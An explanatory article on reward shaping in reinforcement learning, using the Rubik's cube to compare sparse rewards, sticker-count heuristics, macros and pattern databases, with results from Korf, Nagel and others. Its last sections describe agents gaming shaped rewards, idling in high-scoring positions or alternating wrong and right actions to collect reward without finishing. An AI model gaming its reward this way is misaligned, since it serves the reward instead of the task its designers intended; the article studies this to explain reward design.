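# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: what the Rubik's cube shows about sparse goals, distance heuristics and unintended incentives

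## The Rubik's cube as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. A designer decides what earns reward. The obvious choice is often to reward only the finished result, but an agent that begins by acting at random may never produce that result, and then it has nothing to learn from. The common remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds smaller rewards along the way, for things like signs of progress or using few steps. These can speed up learning, but they can also teach the agent to do something other than the task.

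The Rubik's cube is convenient for studying both effects. Mathematicians know exactly how many positions it has and how many moves the farthest one is from the solution, and programs can compute the shortest solution from a given position. A designer can therefore compare an intermediate reward with the real distance to the goal, which is rarely possible in other tasks.

### Pieces, turns and distances

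The standard cube has 26 visible pieces: six centres with one sticker each, twelve edges with two and eight corners with three. That makes 54 stickers, nine on each face. The centres keep their places relative to one another, so each centre determines the colour its face must be. The cube is solved when every sticker matches the centre of its face.

Turning a face by 90 degrees moves its four corners and four edges. Each of the six faces can turn in two directions, so there are 12 quarter turns. In the usual notation, R is a clockwise quarter turn of the right face and R′ is a counterclockwise one. F, B, L, U and D work the same way for the front, back, left, up and down faces. A 180-degree turn counts as two moves in the quarter-turn metric and as one in the face-turn metric, which therefore has 18 available moves instead of 12.

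The Rubik's cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹, and only one of them is solved. The eight corners can be arranged in 8! ways. Each corner has three possible orientations, but the orientations of seven determine that of the eighth, which gives a factor of 3⁷. The twelve edges can be arranged in 12! ways. Each edge has two possible orientations, but the orientations of eleven determine that of the twelfth, which gives a factor of 2¹¹. The permutations of the corners and edges must be both even or both odd, which halves the total to 8! × 3⁷ × 12! × 2¹¹ ÷ 2.

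The true distance of a position is the smallest number of moves needed to solve the cube from it. In *God's Number is 20*, Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010) used about 35 years of processor time donated by Google to prove that no position is more than 20 face turns from solved. Rokicki and Davidson (2014) showed in *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* that the maximum is 26 when moves are counted in quarter turns. Hardly any positions are that extreme, but nearly all are far from solved. Rokicki and Davidson estimate that more than nine in ten are 20, 21 or 22 quarter turns away. Only about 7.5 billion positions are within ten quarter turns, so a random position has roughly a 1 in 5.8 billion chance of being that close.

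Every quarter turn moves the cube exactly one step nearer to solved or one step further away. A single turn cannot change the true distance by more than one. It also cannot leave the distance unchanged, because every position is either an even or an odd permutation and each quarter turn switches it from one to the other.

### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning terms, a position of the cube is a state and a quarter turn is an action. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, and receives the next state and a reward. The same turn from the same position always has the same result. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each of the twelve turns in every state. A table could not hold these probabilities for all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, so the policy is usually a neural network whose parameters are adjusted gradually during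 training.

An episode is one attempt at the cube. It starts from a scrambled position and ends when the agent solves the cube or reaches a step limit. In her bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen University, *Investigating Policy Gradient Methods for Rubik's Cube*, Nagel (2025) tried to solve the cube by reinforcement learning alone, without search or worked examples. She allowed one step for cubes scrambled with a single turn, 25 steps for scrambles of up to ten turns, and 50 steps for scrambles of up to 26. The last limit is nearly twice the greatest possible distance, so a competent agent doesn't need to find the shortest solution.

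The agent tries to maximize its return, which is the sum of the rewards in the episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of later rewards falls. If the reward is 1 for the step that solves the cube and 0 for all other steps, a solution in n quarter turns has a return of γⁿ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 for a one-turn solution, 0.39 for a ten-turn solution and 0.07 for a 26-turn solution. Discounting therefore favours shorter solutions, even though the reward contains no term for speed.

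A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state under a given policy. For a policy that always follows a shortest route, the value of a position at true distance d, counted in quarter turns, is γᵈ⁻¹. An agent with this function could solve any cube by repeatedly moving to whichever of the twelve positions one turn away has the highest value. This value and the true distance carry the same information, and much of the work on the cube is finding a usable approximation of one or the other.

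### Why a reward for solving teaches so little

A reward of 1 for the solved cube and 0 otherwise is sparse, meaning that it is constant everywhere except at the goal. It states the goal well, because with γ below 1 the policy with the highest return solves every position in the fewest quarter turns. McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues used a variant in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018) that gives 1 at the solved cube and −1 everywhere else. That reward is also sparse, because it is the same in every unsolved position.

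The difficulty comes from the way an agent learns. Nagel began with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm in the family of policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. For each step t of an episode it changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α γᵗ Gₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

The last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the chosen turn aₜ more probable in state sₜ. Gₜ is the return from that step on, and α is a small constant. Turns that preceded a high return become more probable. If the agent makes fifty turns and never solves the cube, every Gₜ is zero, so the episode leaves the network unchanged. A reward of −1 per step hardly helps, because all unsuccessful episodes of the same length then have the same return, whichever turns the agent chose, and the resulting updates are noise that averages to zero.

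Learning therefore depends on how often an untrained agent solves the cube by luck. If the cube is scrambled with R and then U, only one of the 12 × 12 = 144 possible sequences of two quarter turns solves it, U′ followed by R′. An agent that picks turns at random therefore has a 0.69% chance of solving it in two turns, the figure that Nagel gives for two scrambling turns. A few two-turn positions are easier. The agent can undo R and L in either order, and it can undo a half turn by turning the face twice in either direction. A third random turn doesn't raise the chance, because an odd number of quarter turns can never solve a cube at an even distance. Longer episodes add some chance of success, but eleven of the twelve possible first turns move the cube scrambled with R and U further from solved, and only one moves it closer.

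The chance of solving the cube with random turns shrinks by a factor of twelve with each further scrambling turn. The table below lists the chances beside Rokicki and Davidson's counts of positions. The chances are for a position with a single shortest solution, when the agent makes exactly as many random turns as that solution needs.

| Quarter turns from solved | Positions at that distance | Chance of solving by random turns |
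|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 in 12 |
| 2 | 114 | 1 in 144 |
| 3 | 1,068 | 1 in 1,728 |
| 4 | 10,011 | 1 in 20,736 |
| 6 | 878,880 | 1 in 3 million |
| 8 | 76,843,595 | 1 in 430 million |
| 10 | 6,701,836,858 | 1 in 62 billion |

If a cube is scrambled so thoroughly that all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions are equally likely, they remain equally likely after each random turn. Every step therefore has a 1 in 4.3 × 10¹⁹ chance of landing on the solved cube, and a 50-step episode has at most about a 1 in 865 quadrillion chance of success. A simulator running a billion episodes per second would take at least 27 years on average to produce its first reward. Nagel's longest training runs had 100,000 episodes. McAleer and colleagues note that an agent starting from random positions might never solve the cube, and so might never receive a learning signal.

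An agent does learn something from a sparse reward when some starting positions are close enough to solved that it can solve them by chance. Nagel trained one agent with the sparse reward on cubes scrambled with 1 to 26 quarter turns. After 50,000 episodes, it solved 10.35% of the test cubes from the same range. Scrambles of one, two or three turns make up three of the 26 lengths, or 11.5%, so the score is about what an agent would get by solving most of the very short scrambles and almost nothing else.

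Researchers call this an exploration problem because the agent has to come across good behaviour before the reward can reinforce it. Stating the goal more clearly would not help, as an experiment with language models illustrates. A language model can tell what a solved cube looks like without any training reward. *CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave such models the colours of all 54 stickers as text and let them write code to turn the cube. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, solved 75% of the cubes that were one to four moves from solved. It solved none at 8, 12, 16 or 20 moves, although it made about 438,000 turns per attempt on average. It searched systematically but could not discard enough unpromising branches to keep the search manageable. When Gao and colleagues supplied a program that computes shortest solutions, GPT-5 solved 95% of the deeper cubes, so its difficulty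 had been in finding a route.

### Rewards added along the way

Two broad methods give a learning agent more successes to learn from. The first starts training near the solved cube and works outward, which is how learning programs eventually mastered the puzzle. The second leaves the starting positions alone and adds rewards for intermediate steps. The task's own reward plus these additions is called a shaped reward.

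Definitions of reward shaping differ on whether it must preserve the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) at one point describes shaping as changing the reward to improve learning "without altering the optimal policy". Elsewhere it describes shaping more loosely, as extra incentives or penalties that make a problem easier to learn, a technique with roots in animal training. The looser description fits what designers do, since many of their rewards don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The survey also lists among the pitfalls of reward design "easy" solutions that miss the true objective and loopholes that an agent can exploit.

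On the cube, the most natural intermediate reward is for correct stickers. The sticker score is the share of the 54 stickers that match the colour of their face's centre. A solved cube scores 1, and a single quarter turn puts twelve stickers on the wrong faces, which lowers the score to 42/54, or 0.78. The score can never fall below 6/54, or 0.11, because the six centres always match themselves. A designer can reward the score itself at every step (a level reward) or only the change in the score (a difference reward). Gao and colleagues offered their language models a difference reward based on the number of correct stickers. Nagel also built her main reward from the sticker score, so that her agent would get feedback before it ever solved a cube. Both rewards use the score as a distance heuristic, an easily computed estimate of the true distance to the solved cube, but it estimates that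 distance poorly.

A move penalty is a fixed deduction for every turn, meant to discourage needless moves. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the goal is worth 10 and every other square is worth −1. Applied to the cube without discounting, this reward gives a total of 10 for a one-turn solution, 0 for an eleven-turn solution, and −15 for a solution in 26 quarter turns. The penalty favours short solutions once the agent can find any, but it doesn't help the agent choose between turns, since it is the same for all of them.

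Some designers also penalize illegal moves. All twelve quarter turns are legal in every position, so an agent that can only choose among them will never incur the penalty. It matters for an agent that can output something else, such as a language model that writes its moves as text and may write one that does not exist.

The remaining addition is a bonus for solving the cube, on top of the reward for correct stickers. Without it, the agent may earn only a little more for solving the cube than for reaching an unsolved position with many correct stickers. Nagel added such a bonus to give her agent a reason to finish, and capped it at about twice her usual rewards.

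An added reward can speed up learning, but it can also change what the agent learns. The effect depends partly on whether the policy with the highest shaped return still solves the cube, which is a mathematical question, and partly on the training itself. Even if solving the cube remains the best policy, an agent that improves by small steps may settle on a worse one, because every small change from there lowers its return.

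## Why a cube that looks nearly solved can be far from solved

Four positions show that a cube with more correct stickers can be much further from solved than a cube with fewer. The sticker score would guide an agent well if such cases were unusual.

A cube one face turn from solved has 42 correct stickers, but Nagel shows a position with 44 that is 17 quarter turns from solved. One face turn replaces at most two quarter turns, so this position is at least nine face turns from solved.

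Positions with equal scores can differ even more in their distance from solved. Turning each face of a solved cube by 180 degrees, in the order U, D, F, B, R, L, produces the checkerboard. Each face then shows its own colour on its centre and corners, and the opposite face's colour on its four edges. In the superflip, every corner is correct and every edge piece is in its correct place but flipped, so its two colours are on the wrong faces. Both patterns have the same 30 correct stickers, the six centres and the 24 corner stickers, so a heuristic based only on which stickers are correct gives them the same value. Yet the checkerboard can be solved in six face turns, all of them half turns. Michael Reid proved in 1995 that the superflip needs the maximum of 20 face turns.

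| Position | Correct stickers | Sticker score | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn from solved | 42 | 0.78 | 1 face turn |
| Nagel's example | 44 | 0.81 | 17 quarter turns |
| Checkerboard | 30 | 0.56 | at most 6 face turns |
| Superflip | 30 | 0.56 | 20 face turns |

The superflip has 30 correct stickers, more than twice the average for a random position, but it is farther from solved than almost all random positions. In a random position, each of the 48 stickers outside the centres has a one in six chance of matching its face. On average eight of them match, which makes 14 correct stickers with the six centres.

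The score is also a poor guide to individual turns. Half turns of L, R, B, F, D and U, in that order, solve the checkerboard, but they take the number of correct stickers from 30 to 26, 22, 26, 30, 42 and finally 54. No other first turn would raise the count, since every quarter turn lowers it to 22 and every half turn lowers it to 26. Every turn of the superflip lowers the count to 22. Nagel describes a position only three quarter turns from solved in which the correct turn lowers the score and a wrong turn slightly raises it.

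### Korf's test on every position of a smaller cube

Simple measures of progress could still work on average, even if they fail for a few striking positions. Richard Korf, a computer scientist then at Columbia University, tested this in *Macro-Operators* (1985) on the 2×2×2 cube, which has eight corner pieces and no edges or centres. He treated one corner as fixed, because turning the whole cube in one's hand does not change the puzzle. The other seven corners have 7! × 3⁶ = 3,674,160 possible arrangements, counted in the same way as the larger cube's corners. Three faces can turn by 90 degrees in either direction or by 180 degrees, and Korf counted each of these nine turns as one move.

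His program worked outward from the solved cube. It listed all positions one move away, then all new positions two moves away, and continued until it had the true distance of every position. The farthest positions were 11 moves from solved and the average was 8.76. Korf then calculated four heuristics for every position:

- the number of pieces in their correct position and orientation
- one point for each piece in its correct position and one for each piece in its correct orientation
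- the number of neighbouring pairs that fit together correctly, wherever they are on the cube
- the number of moves that each piece would need if the others did not matter, added up over all pieces

For each value of each heuristic, Korf averaged the true distances of all positions with that value. If a heuristic were useful, this average would fall as the pieces came closer to their solved arrangement. Instead, almost all the averages were within 10% of 8.76 moves, or between about 7.9 and 9.6. Apart from the solved cube itself, no group of positions with the same heuristic value was even one move closer to solved than average. The only clear exception to the flat pattern was that the positions that scored closest to the solved cube were farther from it than average. Korf concluded that none of the four heuristics had any positive correlation with distance from the goal. His attempts to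 use them to shorten searches on the 3×3×3 cube also failed.

The averages are flat partly because so few positions are close to solved. A cube one move from solved has four of its seven movable pieces out of place and three correct. But 16,275 positions have exactly three correct pieces, and only nine of those are one move from solved, so they have almost no effect on the average.

Counting also suggests why the positions that looked closest to solved were farther from solved than average. An unsolved 2×2×2 cube can have at most five of its seven movable pieces correct, and 105 positions have five. None of these is one move from solved, because every move displaces four pieces. To fix the last two pieces, a solver has to move correct ones and then put them back, which takes many moves.

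The experiment is strong evidence about scrambled cubes but weaker evidence about cubes near the goal. At most 2,332 of the 3.67 million positions are within four moves of solved, so a heuristic could work well on those positions without visibly changing Korf's averages. Such a heuristic would be little help to an agent that starts from a random position, because the agent would first have to reach one of them. Korf also tested only four heuristics, though he wrote that they were the best he could come up with and that no others were suggested in the literature on the cube.

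### Subgoals that a solver has to undo

The solved cube divides naturally into subgoals, such as putting each piece in its correct position and orientation. The General Problem Solver, an early artificial intelligence program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, worked through such subgoals one at a time. Its method requires the subgoals to be serializable, meaning that a solver can complete them in some order without ever undoing an earlier one.

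The cube's natural subgoals are non-serializable, meaning that once some pieces are in place, a solver generally has to move them again to place the rest. Korf noted that all the published solutions temporarily undo finished parts of the cube. A difference reward based on correct stickers is therefore negative at some of the steps these methods require.

Korf allowed two exceptions. The first is when the only subgoal is to solve the whole cube, which leaves nothing to undo but does not help anyone solve it. The second is the subgoal of reaching a position one move closer to solved. *Learning to Solve Problems by Searching for Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1983) explains this exception by sorting all positions into layers according to their true distance from solved. A solver can move inward one layer at a time and never has to go back. But Korf knew no way to determine the layers except brute-force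 search, and no way to store them more compactly than in an exhaustive table.

At one byte per position, such a table takes less than 4 megabytes for the 2×2×2 cube and about 43 billion gigabytes for the 3×3×3 cube. Searching from scratch for each scramble is also impractical, since Korf estimated that a computer trying a million turns per second would need 700,000 years on average to solve one 3×3×3 cube by brute force.

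Korf's solution was to change the moves available to the solver. A macro is a fixed sequence of moves that a program treats as a single action. *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (Korf, 1982) describes a program with a table of 238 macros for the 3×3×3 cube. Each macro puts one more piece in place. It may disturb finished pieces along the way, but it restores them by the end. With these macros, the program can complete the subgoals in a fixed order without any search.

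The program took about 15 minutes to find its macros on a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the time. It found macros of up to eleven moves by searching in both directions, and made the rest by joining shorter macros together. Its solutions averaged about 90 moves, far more than necessary. Korf also suggested that a program could follow an ordinary measure of progress until it reached a local maximum, where any single move makes the measure worse, and then use a macro to jump to a better position.

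### How much one turn changes

Subgoals are difficult to use because every turn moves many stickers at once. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (Allen, Katz and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021) measured how much this matters for the goal-count heuristic, which is the number of variables in a state that differ from the goal. The paper's cube has 48 variables, one for the position of each sticker outside the centres. A quarter turn changes 20 of them, eight on the turned face and twelve around its sides. The sticker score registers only the twelve, because the other eight still match the colour of their face.

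Goal counting works best when a solver can fix each variable without affecting the rest. On the cube, a turn that puts one sticker in the right place also moves 19 others, some of which may already have been correct. Allen and colleagues define effect size as the largest number of variables that an action can change. They expected goal counting to become less accurate as effect size increased.

The suitcase lock is a puzzle invented to vary the effect size without changing anything else. It has a row of dials, and the goal is a particular combination. Each action moves a fixed set of dials forward or back by one digit. The puzzle is an ordinary combination lock if every action moves one dial, but if actions move several, correcting one dial may spoil others.

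Allen and colleagues computed the true distance between every pair of states for two small locks, each with 1,024 states. They then measured the correlation between true distance and goal count. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Average number of dials changed per action | Correlation, 10 dials with 2 digits | Correlation, 5 dials with 4 digits |
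|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.020 | – |
| 6 to 9 | 0.000 | – |

The correlation drops most when an action changes two dials instead of one, so even a little interference causes most of the loss. The correlation for the four-digit lock is below 1 even without interference, because goal counting ignores how many digits away a wrong dial is. A turn of the cube changes 42% of its variables, equivalent to about four dials on the ten-dial lock, where the correlation is 0.06. This comparison is rough because the cube's turns follow a regular pattern, while the lock's actions change randomly chosen sets of dials.

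An inaccurate goal count makes a search much longer. Allen and colleagues used greedy best-first search, which keeps a list of the states it has found and always continues from the one with the lowest goal count. For a lock with 20 dials, each with two possible digits, their formulas imply that the search generates at most 400 states if each action changes one dial, but may generate about 21 million if each action changes 19.

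The same search, run on 100 cubes with scrambles of 12 to 29 quarter turns, generated 2 million states for each cube and solved none of them. The best positions it found had 11.8 misplaced stickers on average, so the search reached cubes that looked mostly solved but failed to finish them.

The last step of a solution explains much of this failure. A cube that is one quarter turn from solved has exactly 20 misplaced stickers. Greedy search will not continue from that position while its list contains any position with fewer than 20, and billions of such positions exist. Allen and colleagues make the same argument about locks whose actions change nearly all the dials.

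The greedy search solved every cube once macros were added to the ordinary turns, with the plain goal count still as its heuristic. It generated about 171,000 states on average. To find the macros, Allen and colleagues searched for short sequences of turns that leave as few stickers as possible changed at the end, however many they move on the way. This search did not use the goal, and it kept 576 macros. It took a million simulated turns, done once for all 100 cubes.

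A comparison with other macros shows that their small effects made the difference.

| Actions available to the search | Cubes solved | States generated per cube | Misplaced stickers in best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns only | 0% | over 2 million | 11.8 |
| With 576 random macros | 0% | over 2 million | 16.4 |
| With 576 learned macros | 100% | 171,331 | 0 |
| With 576 expert macros | 100% | 30,229 | 0 |

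The search did worse with the random macros than with no macros. They gave it more actions to try, and those actions changed many stickers. The expert macros were six sequences like those competitive solvers memorize, along with all their rotations, reflections and reversals.

One of the six, L′ B L F′ L′ B′ L F, moves three corners and leaves everything else in place. The first three turns, L′ B L, replace one corner of the front layer and disturb several pieces behind it. F′ then turns the front layer, which brings a different corner to that spot. L′ B′ L reverses the first three turns, which restores the pieces behind the front layer but now acts on the new corner. The last turn, F, brings the front layer back. After these eight quarter turns, only nine stickers have changed place. For a program that has this macro, a cube with those three corners misplaced is one action from solved, so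 its low goal count now correctly indicates that it is nearly solved.

When Allen and colleagues replaced the solved cube with randomly chosen target positions, the search with learned macros still reached all of them with about the same effort. But the solutions were long, averaging 378 quarter turns with the learned macros and 319 with the expert ones, while human speed solvers need about 60 moves. Macros made the goal count good enough to find a solution, but it remained a poor estimate of the number of turns needed.

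### Exact distances for parts of the cube

After his 1985 experiment, Korf thought that a useful heuristic for the cube, if there was one, would probably be very complex, and that people do not solve the puzzle with heuristics. His 1997 paper, *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, showed that a heuristic can guide a program to the shortest solution. It reported the first optimal solutions of random 3×3×3 cubes, with a median length of 18 face turns.

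A pattern database is a table of exact distances for part of a puzzle. To build one for the corners, a program ignores the edges and works outward from the solved arrangement, recording how many moves each arrangement of the corners needs. There are 8! × 3⁷ = 88,179,840 arrangements, 24 times the number of positions of the 2×2×2 cube, because the centres of the larger cube distinguish the 24 ways of holding the same block of corners. This number is small enough to make a complete table practical, which was impossible for the whole cube. According to a TU Berlin course page, the distances are small enough to store two in each byte, so the table needs only about 44 megabytes.

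Korf combined the corner table with tables for two sets of edges. Each table gives a lower bound on the true distance, because solving the whole cube also solves the part that table covers. The program uses the largest of the three bounds. According to the TU Berlin page, it cannot add them because one turn can move pieces from several tables, and the sum would count that turn more than once.

The search method, iterative-deepening A*, relies on these lower bounds. It sets a limit on solution length and explores sequences of turns, abandoning a sequence as soon as the turns already made plus the lower bound for the remaining ones exceed the limit. If it finds no solution, it raises the limit and starts again. Because the lower bound never overestimates the remaining distance, the program never abandons a solution that fits within the limit, and the first one it finds is as short as possible.

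Korf's earlier heuristics, from 1985, added up the moves each piece would need by itself, without accounting for how moving one piece disturbs others. The corner table instead gives the number of moves needed to solve all eight corners together, so it includes all the interference among them. It still leaves out the interference between corners and edges. In both the checkerboard and the superflip, every corner is in place, so the corner table gives a distance of 0 and only the edge tables provide any guidance.

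The program therefore still has to search, and the amount of searching depends on the size of the tables. Korf proposed that the running time multiplied by the memory used roughly equals the number of positions of the puzzle, so doubling the memory would halve the time. Nagel points out that large pattern databases take a lot of computation to build, can take up several gigabytes, and work only for the puzzle they were made for. Later programs replaced the tables with neural networks that learned to estimate the distance.

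## What agents learn when they are paid for correct stickers

The sticker score estimates distance badly, but a learning agent does not have to raise it with every turn. The agent also observes the whole cube, and with enough practice it could learn when a drop in the score leads to a solution. To see how well this works, Nagel trained agents on the 3×3×3 cube with several rewards, most of them based on the score, and counted how many cubes they solved.

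### A reward for each new best score

Nagel's agents could make any of the twelve quarter turns or leave the cube as it was. The policy was a small neural network, whose best version had ten layers of 256 units and fewer than a million parameters. As with the sparse reward, each agent trained for 50,000 episodes on cubes scrambled with 1 to 26 quarter turns, with each number equally likely. She then tested it on 10,000 scrambled cubes from the same range and averaged the results of four training runs. This was a student project, and larger networks with longer training might do better.

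She suspected that a level reward, paid for the score itself, would teach an agent to settle for high scores without solving the cube. Her standard reward therefore pays only when the score is higher than at any earlier point in the episode. If qₜ is the score after step t and b is the best earlier score, a new best earns

rₜ = √(qₜ × (qₜ − b))

and any other step earns zero. This follows her description. The formula printed in the thesis subtracts qₜ from b instead, which would put a negative number under the root at every new best.

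Raising the best count from 14 correct stickers to 20 earns √(0.37 × 0.11) = 0.20. Solving a cube whose best count was 42 earns √(1 × 0.22) = 0.47. Because of the square root, the same progress earns more when it is spread over several turns. Going from 30 to 42 correct stickers in one turn earns 0.42, while going from 30 to 36 and then to 42 earns 0.57 before discounting.

The reward also depends on the best score so far, which is not in the basic network's input. The same turn in the same position can earn 0.4 in one episode and nothing in another, so its value is harder to learn. Nagel wanted frequent feedback, but new best scores became rare once an agent had reached a good score. In 50-step episodes, rewards almost disappeared after 20 steps.

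### What each reward achieved

Nagel also tried three additions to the standard reward. The first was a small reward for improving on the previous position, even if the score was not a new best, and the second was the bonus for solving the cube. The third was an entropy term, which encourages exploration by giving slightly more reward for actions to which the policy gave a low probability. At the weight that worked best, this term added 0.0046 for an action with a probability of 1% and 0.0001 for one with a probability of 90%.

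The table shows the share of test cubes solved, with every cube scrambled by 1 to 26 quarter turns. The discount factor γ was 0.75 except in the last row.

| Reward | Cubes solved | Standard deviation over four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 for solving, otherwise 0 | 10.4% | 0.8 points |
| Level: the sticker score at every step | 10.7% | 0.8 points |
| Standard: improvement on the best score so far | 16.2% | 1.0 points |
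| Standard, plus improvement on the previous position | 16.6% | 1.1 points |
| Standard, plus entropy term | 17.6% | 0.5 points |
| Standard, plus solving bonus | 19.5% | 0.7 points |
| Standard, plus solving bonus and entropy term | 20.5% | 0.4 points |
| The same, with γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 0.3 points |

The best result is equivalent to completely solving just under six of the 26 scramble lengths, compared with just under three for the sparse and level rewards.

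The level reward did no better than the sparse one, since the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs. Rewarding only new best scores added almost six points, and the solving bonus added another three. The smaller gains are less certain. Two of the three weights Nagel tried for the entropy term gave 16.0% and 15.3%, slightly below the standard reward.

She had also tuned the network and the discount factor using the standard reward, which may have put the sparse and level rewards at a disadvantage. Changing the learning rate alone had raised the success rate from 13.4% to 16.2%, nearly as much as the bonus did.

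Success fell quickly once scrambles were longer than three or four turns, and the basic network consistently failed beyond 13 turns. In a shorter experiment, an agent trained on scrambles of one to ten turns solved 12.4% of cubes scrambled with 4 to 10 turns but 1.6% of those scrambled with 7 to 10. Gao and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a small policy gradient network, which solved 75% of cubes one to four moves from solved and none that were eight or more moves away.

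The 2×2×2 cube was much easier. With the bonus and the entropy term, Nagel's agents solved 61.5% of cubes scrambled with 1 to 14 quarter turns. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, solved 80.0%. These results are surprising because Korf had found that measures much like the sticker score give almost no information about distance on this cube.

Agents can evidently learn something from such a reward when the puzzle is small. Nagel thinks the result suggests that her method can generalize to some extent. Memorization may also have helped, since the 2×2×2 cube has only 3.67 million positions and an agent can make 2.5 million visits, counting repeats, in 50,000 episodes of 50 steps.

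### Two positions where the agent got stuck

Nagel looked at individual attempts to see what went wrong. On a cube scrambled with four turns, the agent raised the score with every turn and solved it in four. On a cube scrambled with five, it made two good turns and reached the position three turns from solved where the correct turn lowers the score and a wrong one raises it. The agent took the wrong turn and kept moving further from the solution until the episode ended.

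She concluded that her reward may put too much emphasis on the score. Yet the correct turn can be worth more under the reward formula in such a position. Suppose the best count so far is 30 correct stickers and the wrong turn raises it to 32, which earns 0.15 immediately. The correct route earns nothing for its first turn, 0.42 for its second and 0.47 for its third, which solves the cube. The second turn earns 0.42 because a cube one turn from solved always has 42 correct stickers. With γ = 0.75, these rewards are together worth 0.58. Making the wrong turn, reversing it and then solving the cube would be worth only 0.46.

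An agent can still learn the wrong turn, because REINFORCE credits each turn with the rewards that followed it in the agent's own attempts. If the agent seldom finds the last two turns, the correct turn usually brings no reward, while the wrong one brings 0.15 every time. In this example, ignoring other rewards, the correct turn brings more on average only once the agent completes the solution in about one attempt in four. Until then, each small update makes the wrong turn more likely. The agent is at a local optimum, even though a policy with a higher return exists.

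The other failure involved the position with 44 correct stickers that is 17 quarter turns from solved. Every turn from there lowers the score, and the agent earns nothing more until it exceeds 44. A position one turn from solved would earn nothing, because it has only 42 correct stickers. Solving the cube would earn 0.43, but at γ = 0.75 a reward on the seventeenth turn is discounted to 1% of its value, which leaves 0.004. The reward is then almost as sparse as one given only for solving the cube, and the agent will not find a solution 17 turns away by chance.

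Nagel hoped that a recurrent network would escape such traps because it could remember earlier positions. On the 3×3×3 cube, it sometimes went back one or two turns but often returned to the same position, and it solved only 13.9% of the test cubes. She also added a critic, a second network that estimates future returns. The best version with a critic solved 20.7%, compared with 20.5% for the same reward without one. When both networks settled into a local optimum, the critic overestimated the value of familiar positions that did not lead to a solution.

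In *DeepQube*, another student project, Cheng, Esparaz and Liu found a related weakness on the 2×2×2 cube. They trained an agent to solve half of the first layer, then three quarters, then all of it. A second network, trained on known solutions, finished the cube. Together, the agent and the second network solved 96.2% of 5,000 test cubes.

In one failure, all four pieces of the first layer were already in that layer but wrongly arranged, so the solver had to take some out and put them back. The students suspected that training in stages had taught the agent to head for partial solutions that it later had to undo. But they estimated that only about 0.12% of positions, or about six in 5,000, have all four pieces in the layer, so such positions cannot explain most of the 190 failures.

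Sticker feedback can also affect an agent that has never trained on it. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5 their sticker-based difference reward as feedback, its success rate on cubes one to four moves from solved was 65%, compared with 75% without feedback. With feedback on the number of complete faces, the rate was 85%. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 cubes per condition, so the drop from 75% to 65% may be a difference of only two cubes.

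The sticker feedback clearly helped when GPT-5 was given the unfolded cube as an image instead of text, raising its success rate from 20% to 55%. Gao and colleagues think models sometimes relied on the reward numbers instead of the picture. No type of feedback helped any model solve a cube eight or more moves from solved.

### Why a level reward favours waiting

With the level reward, Nagel's agent often stayed in high-scoring positions and avoided turns that would temporarily lower the score. The reward encourages this if solving the cube ends the episode, because the sticker score is always positive and the agent receives it at every step until the cube is solved.

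At the position with 44 correct stickers, an agent that uses the idle action earns 44/54, or 0.81, at each step. With γ = 0.99, idling indefinitely is worth 0.81 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or about 81. A 17-turn solution is worth at most about 16, even if every position along the way earned the maximum of 1. A limit of 50 steps reduces the value of idling to about 32, which is still twice that of the solution.

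An agent can also earn more by waiting when the solution is obvious. One quarter turn from solved, it can earn 1 by solving the cube or 0.78 by waiting for a step. If it waits once and then solves the cube, it earns 0.78 + γ, which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.22. At γ = 0.75, waiting indefinitely earns a discounted total of 3.1. An agent without an idle action can get the same result by turning the face another 90 degrees and back, since both positions have 42 correct stickers.

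A more accurate heuristic would not remove this incentive. Suppose the level reward were 1 − d/26, where d is the true distance in quarter turns. An agent waiting one turn from solved would then earn 0.96 per step, even more than with the sticker score.

Researchers have seen this behaviour in other tasks. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, studied agents that learn from an expert's example. Their reward is a second network's score for how closely each action resembles the expert's. In a simple case, an expert action earns R and any other action earns nothing. An agent can copy the expert until the last step and then, instead of finishing, alternate between a wrong action and an expert one. It gives up R now for γR + γ³R + γ⁵R and so on, which adds up to more than R whenever the discount factor γ is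 above 0.618.

They then trained agents on five tasks in small grid worlds, such as reaching a square or opening a door of a particular colour. When rewards were always positive, the agents succeeded in 3% of trials on the easiest task and in none on the other four. Their episodes always ran to the time limit. When rewards were always negative, the agents succeeded in every trial of the two tasks that could end only at the goal. The rewards came from imitation rather than stickers, but the positive ones, like sticker rewards, gave the agent something for every step it stayed.

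A level reward can avoid the problem if unsolved positions carry a penalty. Lin and Liang (2024), in *Solving Rubik's Cube Without Tricky Sampling*, used such a reward on the 2×2×2 cube. They trained a network to estimate how many moves separate two positions, then set the reward to the negative base-1.2 logarithm of the estimated distance to the solved cube. A position one move away earns 0, one 14 moves away earns about −14.5, and solving the cube earns 100. The resulting policy solved 99.4% of 50,000 scrambled cubes without search.

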